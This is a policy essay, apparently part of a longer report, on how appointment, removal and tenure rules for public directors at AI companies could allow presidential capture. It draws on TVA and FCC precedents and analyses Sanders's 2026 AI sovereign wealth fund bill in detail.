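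The dismissals may have mattered more as a warning to the three directors who stayed. They had seen Moore dismissed, and she had often dissented, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump Fires Clean Energy Leader From TVA Board*. Or they may simply have agreed with the new policy, for which TVA cited changes in regulation and rising demand for electricity, some of it from data centres. Whatever their reasons, they gave up a strong position, because the four new directors could not have held a meeting without at least one of them.

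The chair, Bill Renick, resigned in February, and Mitch Graves, one of Trump's four appointees, replaced him (the Daily Memphian's *Memphian named TVA board chair* (2026)). Trump had publicly said he would make life miserable for TVA's chief executive, Moul, according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Reactions to recent departure of TVA boss Moul*. In March Trump directed the board to limit employees' total pay to $500,000 if its annual pay survey supported that figure (RTTNews' *Trump Directs TVA To Implement Reasonable Compensation Limits For Employees* (2026)). On 3 April Moul told the board that he would retire, and the American Public Power Association quotes Graves thanking him for his service. There is no public proof that anyone forced Moul out, but the board could dismiss him at will, and Trump could dismiss the board's members.

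The same dismissals would affect an AI developer differently, because the president would appoint only some of its directors. If he dismissed all three public directors on a board of nine, the other six could still meet and vote. Only founders and investors would then have votes, so a president friendly to the company could end public oversight just by leaving the three seats empty.

### Directors who stay after their terms end

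Many laws let a director "hold over", or stay on after a term ends until a successor arrives. At TVA this can last only until the end of that year's session of Congress. Art Graham's and Bobby Klein's terms ended on 18 May 2026, and both were still on the board in December. WIVK-FM's *TVA Board Faces Potential Quorum Crisis as Two Members Near Departure* (2026) reports that both must go by 3 January 2027, which would leave four directors and no quorum unless the Senate confirms someone first. Democrats will control the Senate from January, so they could keep the board short of a quorum by refusing to confirm anyone. E&E News described a similar position under Biden, before Trump's dismissals, when TVA had five directors and two were serving on expired terms.

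Letting directors hold over after their terms expire keeps seats full but makes the directors less secure. The president can replace a holdover director as soon as the Senate confirms someone else, even if the law protects sitting directors from dismissal. He can also keep a compliant director in place without a new Senate vote by nominating nobody. Limiting holdovers to about six months would reduce both problems but leave some seats empty.

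A quorum requirement can protect a dissenting member from dismissal when a commission has only just enough members to act. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, had three members, the minimum it needs. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat, had stayed on after her term ended in June. *Republicans Race to Give Trump More Power Over the FCC* (Yildirim) cites a letter from Senator Ron Wyden about speculation that Trump would dismiss her once the Senate confirmed a third Republican. Until then, dismissing her would have left the commission without a quorum. *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Thom Tillis held up the nomination because the president had not paired the candidate with a Democrat.

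### Part-terms, reappointment and later jobs

If every replacement started a new full term, a few resignations in the same year would make several terms end together, and the staggering would gradually disappear. TVA's law prevents this by giving a replacement only the rest of the predecessor's term, so an appointment can be very short. When Graham voted on the coal plants, he had three months left and needed another nomination from Trump to keep his seat. Trump has since renominated him. Graham might have voted the same way with five years left.

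On 3 December 2026 Trump sent the Senate four more TVA nominations. The Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Chattanooga lawyer nominated to TVA board* (2026) reports that one nominee, Nelwyn Inman, would serve the rest of a term ending in May 2027 and then another until 2032. She would not need to earn an early reappointment, but Trump's choice would hold the seat for more than three years after his presidency ends.

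Directors limited to a single term have no reason to try to earn another. A Federal Reserve governor who has served a full fourteen-year term can't have a second, but someone who first completes a predecessor's term can then receive a full one, which is how Alan Greenspan stayed for more than eighteen years. A law for public directors could prevent this by counting a part-term as the only term. The drawbacks of a single term are that the board loses good directors as well as bad ones, and directors have less reason to work hard in their last few years.

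Directors who can't be reappointed may still want a cabinet post, an ambassadorship or a job at an AI developer. A four-year ban on other federal appointments after they leave the board would usually outlast the term of the president who had promised one. A similar ban on working for developers would stop companies from offering jobs as rewards, but it would discourage AI researchers from becoming directors, because their skills could be out of date by the time they returned. A shorter ban, with pay while it lasts, might make more of these researchers willing to serve.

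Temporary appointments could also undo a careful selection process. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president fill many Senate-confirmed posts with acting officials, but not seats on boards that run independent agencies or government corporations. Congress didn't write the Act for public seats at private companies, so a new law should settle how to fill vacancies in those seats. It could require the appointing body to choose a substitute along with each director, so that a president who forced a director out would not choose the replacement.

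### How long terms can entrench appointees

Rules that prevent a president from capturing a board also make it hard for a successor to undo a capture. If a president had filled all seven seats on a board like the Federal Reserve's, the next president would have to wait eight years for enough terms to expire to appoint a majority. Early departures might not shorten the wait much, because loyal directors can postpone leaving until a friendly president is in office. The members whom Fidesz chose for Hungary's Media Council in 2010 had nine-year terms, so an opposition that won the 2014 election would have faced them for another five years.

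Outgoing directors may also try to protect their staff. After Democrats won control of Georgia's state government in November 2026, members of the state's mostly Republican election board circulated draft bylaws that would protect its executive director and full-time staff from dismissal for a year after any change in membership. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s election board faces a reckoning after Democratic sweep* (2026) reports that the board discussed the draft but did not adopt it. At an AI developer, public directors with enough allies could similarly give a compliant chief executive a long contract before their terms ended.

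The danger is greatest when a law creates the seats, because the sitting president may fill all of them. When Congress enlarged TVA's board in 2004, it let the president nominate six directors together, with initial terms ending in 2007, 2009 and 2011, two in each year. This staggered later appointments, but one president still chose all six. A law on AI developers could divide the first appointments between the president and the opposition. It could also assign initial terms by lot, as the first US Senate did in 1789, so that the president couldn't reserve the longest ones for his closest allies.

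At-will removal is the fastest remedy for entrenchment, since the next president could dismiss Inman as easily as Trump dismissed Moore. But every later president would have the same power. Staggered ten-year terms may be a better compromise. On a board of seven, a president would need about 5.7 years to appoint a majority. A one-term president couldn't do so, but a two-term successor would have time to replace the majority of a captured board.

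### If the decisive choices fall within one presidency

Staggering spreads appointments over several presidencies, which helps most if the important decisions are spread out too. But if AI systems take over much of the work of improving their successors, a developer's choices about training and access over two or three years could matter more than all its later ones. The next president might then appoint a majority of the public directors only after the incumbent had used the models to secure a lasting advantage.

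This objection would be weaker if AI developers already had public directors whom several presidents had appointed. Long terms would then work well, because the sitting president could replace few of those directors in time. But the leading American developers appear to have no such directors, so the first group appointed may make the decisive choices. Who appoints that group probably matters more than whether its members serve five years or fourteen.

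Fast development also makes vacancies more harmful. TVA's board lacked a quorum for more than eight months, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline and came back within about a month in 2026. A developer could train and release several models while the Senate considered one nominee. A substitute who could take over immediately would therefore be more useful at an AI developer than at an electricity company.

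Another drawback of long terms is that directors' expertise can become outdated in a fast-changing field. A director appointed for fourteen years in late 2012 would have joined the board about a decade before OpenAI released ChatGPT and would only now be leaving it. Some directors would keep up with the technology, but others would depend on the company's managers to explain the models the board was supposed to oversee. Shorter terms would bring in people with more recent experience, but would also give each president more seats to fill.

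## The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act as a test case

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill of June 2026, would have let one president appoint all the first officials in charge of the public's votes at AI companies. It appears to be the most detailed American proposal for public directors at these companies, so its clauses are a good test of the rules on appointment, removal and tenure.

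The bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress (Roll Call, 2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no cosponsors and had not spoken to the White House about it. BillTrack50's tracking page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), still showed it in committee in August. The U.S. Senate's official record, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists only the version of 18 June, and no later one appears to exist. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says Sanders plans to revive a different bill then, one that would ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

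### From the president to the boardroom

The bill would impose a tax that companies pay in stock. Any company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would have to issue new shares to the government until it owned half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100. The requirement would apply to every class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes.

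A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. The commission would name representatives to each company's board and use its votes to elect them. A majority of four commissioners could therefore choose many of the directors who hire and dismiss chief executives across the industry.

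Before the bill's text came out, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI* reported that the government would get "equal board representation". The text goes further, requiring the commission to elect "the largest number" of directors that its shares allow. Where shareholders fill each seat by simple vote, that could be the whole board, because some of the other shareholders won't vote. If holders of 80% of the other shares vote, the government's 50% stake gives it 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%. Under cumulative voting, it could be sure of only four seats on a nine-member board.

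At Anthropic, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for some directors, and the Act would reduce their share to about 25%. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects its directors through a special class of stock, and the government would receive half of that class too. The trust and the commission would then have equal votes, so neither could elect anyone without the other's votes. In Delaware, the existing directors stay on during a deadlock, and a shareholder can ask a court to appoint a custodian. A president who controlled the commission could therefore stop the trust from filling its seats, though he could not immediately fill them himself.

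The bill also covers companies that make AI chips, run large data centres or build advanced robots, so the same seven people could vote half the shares of a developer, its chip supplier and the owner of its data centres. A president who failed to persuade the developer's directors might get what he wanted by having the suppliers delay the developer's orders.

### How the president would choose the commissioners

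The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats: the chair, a representative of labour, someone with experience of AI, and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would write the lists for the vice-chair, a fund manager and a privacy expert. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office describes these names as bipartisan in its press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill gives the minority leaders no list. For five seats, the majority leader or Speaker must consult the senior members of both parties on a committee, but need not take their advice. Neither leader has to consult anyone about the chair or vice-chair.

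This makes the Senate much more important than the House. Four commissioners are a majority and the most that the bill allows from one party. A president whose party held only the Senate could therefore fill all four of the majority leader's seats with members of that party. From January 2009 to January 2027, the president's party will have held the Senate for about 16 of 18 years.

The bill doesn't set the number of names a list must contain. If a list has only one name, the majority leader or Speaker effectively chooses the commissioner, while a long list leaves most of the choice to the president. The president must nominate a commissioner within 30 days of receiving a list, but the bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Presidents of both parties have argued that Congress can't restrict their nominations to names supplied by its own members, so a president might treat the lists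 as advice. The bill doesn't bar a White House aide or a campaign manager from becoming a commissioner.

All seven commissioners would serve five-year terms, with no rule to stagger them. Replacements would serve only the rest of their predecessors' terms, so all seven terms would keep ending together. If the first commissioners took office in mid-2027, their terms would all end in mid-2032, a few months before a presidential election, and their successors' terms would end in mid-2037. A president who served from January 2033 to January 2037 would fill a seat only if someone left early, while the presidents before and after would each fill all seven.

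The bill has no holdover rule either, so the commission would be empty if the Senate did not confirm successors in time. By default, a Delaware company needs the owners of a majority of its shares to take part in a shareholders' meeting. Without the government's half of the shares, a company using this rule could not hold a valid meeting or elect directors. A dispute in the Senate could therefore leave the same directors in place at many AI companies at once.

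### The Treasury and the removal clause

The bill's removal clause copies the wording that once protected members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill. The drafters could not have known the result, though the Court had heard the case six months earlier.

Courts would probably treat voting the government's shares as an executive function and let a president dismiss the commissioners at will. The bill makes no provision for such a ruling, so the commission would keep its votes at every company after its members lost their protection from dismissal.

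The executive would have other ways to influence the commission, which the bill places inside the Treasury Department. The commission would have to consult the labour secretary about managing the fund, and the Treasury secretary would value any shares without a market price. The president can dismiss both secretaries. The commission's chair would hire and fire the staff without following civil-service rules, and would need the other commissioners' approval only to employ an executive director. A president with a loyal chair could influence what the other six commissioners learned about a company before they voted.

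Placing the commission in the Treasury could also help a president replace the commissioners he dismissed. The Vacancies Reform Act's exception for certain boards probably wouldn't cover a commission inside a department. The president might therefore be able to name acting commissioners without the Senate's consent, generally for up to 210 days. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies after a dismissal. If it does, acting commissioners could serve long enough to vote at many companies' annual meetings.

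### The representatives on company boards

The bill gives detailed rules for commissioners but very few for the representatives who would sit on the boards. It requires representatives to be "qualified" without defining the word, and sets no term or grounds for removal. The commission could stop supporting a representative at the next annual election. Until then, the representative would have some accidental protection, because Delaware law normally requires a majority of all shares to remove a director between elections, and the government would own exactly half.

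Representatives would have to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Doing so would satisfy their duties to the company even if it harmed the company's finances, and nobody could sue them for advancing those goals. The same protection would cover decisions by the full board, so a founder's allies could no longer threaten shareholder lawsuits to discourage a vote to delay a dangerous model.

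It would also help a representative with a political motive, because "public safety" could justify almost any decision about release or access. Suppose a representative persuades the board to give the president's staff sole use of a new model, supposedly to protect the country from cyberattacks. A shareholder could sue, arguing that the real aim was to help the president. The suit might survive because that is not one of the bill's goals, but the shareholder would have to prove the motive and would probably need White House documents to do so.

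### What the bill gets right

The rules on commissioners' financial interests are strong. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependents could not own stock in the companies. No one who had worked for one of the companies in the previous two years could become a commissioner, and former commissioners would have to wait five years before taking a job at one. These rules would make it harder for a company to win over a commissioner as Crédit Mobilier won over Congressman Brooks. But they don't cover the representatives, who could accept a job from the company the day after leaving its board. They also wouldn't stop a president from promising a commissioner an ambassadorship.

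The commission would pay its costs from the fund, so a hostile Congress could not weaken it by cutting its budget. It would also have to publish every shareholder vote at least quarterly, so outsiders could see whether it replaced directors at one company but not at a friendlier one.

Much of the influence over a developer would not appear in those records, because they cover shareholder votes but not what happens in the boardroom. The bill also calls for an annual report on the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards. As written, the report would cover no one. The drafters presumably meant the representatives.

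The commission could not use its votes to coordinate competitors, or in a way that has that effect. This protects customers from a government that might profit by having the companies raise prices together. But if two companies had equally dangerous models, votes to delay both might break the rule, while a vote to delay only one would not. The ban could therefore discourage the commission from treating companies equally, which is the best way to tell a safety decision from a political favour.

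### If one party controls the White House and Congress

When Sanders introduced the bill, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Republican leaders would have written every list, President Trump would have chosen from them, and a Republican Senate would have voted on his choices. The party limit would have allowed four Republicans, and the other three commissioners could have been independents who agreed with Trump.

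Suppose a later president has the same advantages and wants a developer to soften its model's answers about his record. The chief executive refuses. At the next annual meeting, the commission elects a majority of the directors, who replace the chief executive with someone more willing. The directors call the new rules for the model a public-safety measure against misinformation. The commission's quarterly record shows which directors it supported, but not why they dismissed the chief executive.

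Employees could still leak the plan, and a court might reject the safety explanation, but senators from the president's party would have little reason to investigate. Four willing commissioners could do the same at several developers. That would be more dangerous than a captured board at a single company, because users might not find a competitor that had escaped the pressure.

### If the opposition controls Congress

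*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. *Democrats flip House, Senate in major blow to Trump* (Financial Express, 2026) notes that they will be able to hold up Trump's senior appointments. If the bill were law, Democratic leaders would write all seven lists and a Democratic Senate could reject anyone not on them, so Trump would struggle to get a loyal commission through the normal appointment process.

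The president could, however, stop the commission from working by nominating nobody, or by dismissing four commissioners and leaving three. Three would probably be too few to act, because a body without its own quorum rule usually needs a majority. The founders' directors would then stay in place. A president friendly to the companies might be content with that, and one who wanted more could try to name acting commissioners.

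Democratic leaders would also gain influence over the companies. A commissioner who hoped to stay on the Speaker's list might listen when the Speaker complained about a model's political answers. Divided government would make it harder for a president to use the commission, but the commission would still be open to political pressure.

### El-Sayed's plan for a public majority

Abdul El-Sayed won Michigan's Senate race in November, AP's *Progressive Democrat Abdul El-Sayed wins Michigan Senate race* reports, so he will be able to press for public directors from inside the Senate. His campaign's plan, *First, Do No Harm*, supports Sanders's transfer of half the stock. It would also reserve "50%+1" of the board seats at frontier AI companies for directors whom the public elects or a public body appoints.

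A board of nine would have five public directors. The plan doesn't say who would appoint them. If the president did, he would control the company more directly than under Sanders's bill, which puts a commission in between. If voters chose them, he could not appoint his allies himself, though his party could still pay for their campaigns. A permanent majority of government appointees might also give users First Amendment rights against the company, as it did at Amtrak.

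The plan cites Norway's board seats at the energy company Equinor as a precedent. Norway owns about two thirds of Equinor, but a corporate assembly elects the directors, and serving officials don't sit on the board. Equinor's example supports keeping officials at a distance from the board more than it supports letting a president choose directors.

Some of El-Sayed's other proposals would limit what a captured board could do. The plan would ban mass political surveillance and the use of AI to target dissent, whoever controlled the company. It would also permanently bar public directors from returning to a major technology company, which is much stricter than Sanders's rules for representatives.

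### Sanders's defence and his critics

In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), Sanders called the bill "the best that we could do at the moment" and a major step forward from "giving unilateral and total power to a handful of multi-billionaires". He has a point, because AI companies' founders need no senator's consent and do not have to publish their reasons.

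But the founders' power is spread across competing companies, and Sanders's bill would give one commission half the votes at all of them. His comparison works only if the commission stays independent of the president, and the bill does too little to ensure that.

The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes government stakes, argues in *An End to AI Competition* that fear of retribution could make the other directors change their positions. It also doubts that anyone could enforce the ban on coordination, because representatives with the same goals would tend to vote alike without being told to. Both objections are persuasive. The forum also predicts that the bill would slow innovation, but this is harder to assess because the forum doesn't estimate by how much. Some supporters want to slow development anyway.

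Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute thinks the government could not regulate AI companies neutrally if it owned part of them. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes him as writing that the government "buys from them, taxes them, and investigates them." He distinguishes the plan from the wealth funds of Norway and Alaska, which invest revenue from resources those governments already owned or controlled. According to The Center Square, he believes Sanders "wants political control" and that the Trump administration's own stakes "opened the door" to the bill. He wants the government to unwind those stakes too, so his objection does not depend on which party is in office.

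The planned payments to the public would make DeHaven's problem worse. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. Sanders estimates that value at $7 trillion, so Congress could spend $350 billion, or roughly $1,045 for each American if all of it went to direct payments. If a safety delay cut the value of the shares by 20% for a year, each payment would fall by about $209. An incumbent would have good reason to keep AI share prices high before an election, even if the companies were taking more risk.

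Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who would nationalise AI companies if the markets rejected them, told The Center Square that "tech oligarchs" would keep control and the government would only gain a conflict of interest. This is almost the opposite of what the American Action Forum fears. Either outcome is possible because the bill lets the commission control boards but can't make the commissioners use that power. Presidents made little use of their appointees at Comsat, while Bill Pulte took over the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac within days.

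### Redrafting the weakest clauses

Some of the bill's problems are fairly easy to repair, though every repair has a cost.

| Subject | Possible change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | The majority and minority leaders of each chamber write one list each, and an independent body writes three; every list has three names | The parties can block each other's choices, and voters can't easily tell whom to blame |
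| Terms | Ten-year terms that end about 17 months apart | Poor commissioners stay longer, and their knowledge may become outdated |
| Vacancies | The Senate confirms a substitute with each commissioner, and the president can't name acting ones | Substitutes must avoid conflicts of interest for years and may never serve |
| Location | A separate agency outside the Treasury | The agency must build its own legal and financial staff |
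| Representatives | Fixed terms, the commissioners' conflict rules, and no serving officials | Fewer people with recent AI experience will accept |
| Reports | Representatives' positions and the commission's instructions to them, with a delay for security flaws | Directors may speak less openly |
| Coordination | An exception for published safety rules that apply to every company | Companies could use a safety rule as cover for a cartel |

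With the new lists, a party that controlled the White House and both chambers would write only two of the seven, so it would need two allies from the independent body's lists for a majority. The new terms would let a president fill two or three seats in four years. But neither change would help much if the president could dismiss all seven commissioners, so the removal clause needs a fallback: *If a court allows the president to remove commissioners without cause, the commission shall cast its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders.* Dismissing the commissioners would then give a president no control over their votes. The drawback is that a president could end public oversight as a favour to the companies by dismissing one commissioner and winning the resulting lawsuit.

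The commission's control over whole boards is a greater danger. Congress could let the commission elect at most a third of each company's directors, and require it to vote in proportion to the other shareholders on the remaining seats. On a board of nine, a captured commission would then have three directors and would need two more votes to dismiss a chief executive. But at Anthropic, proportional voting would restore the founders' 50.1% of the effective vote. Sanders may not accept this, because the public could question a reckless founder and sometimes persuade the other directors, but could not overrule them.

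The clause on directors' duties should protect a vote to delay a dangerous model without protecting political favours. Congress could limit the clause to public safety, require the representative to record the evidence for a decision when making it, and add this sentence: *This clause does not protect an act intended to help or harm a candidate, party or officeholder.* A shareholder would still have to prove intent, but could compare the recorded evidence with the company's own test results. Investors could also use the exception to accuse an honest director of political bias, and the lawsuits might make directors more reluctant to delay a dangerous model.
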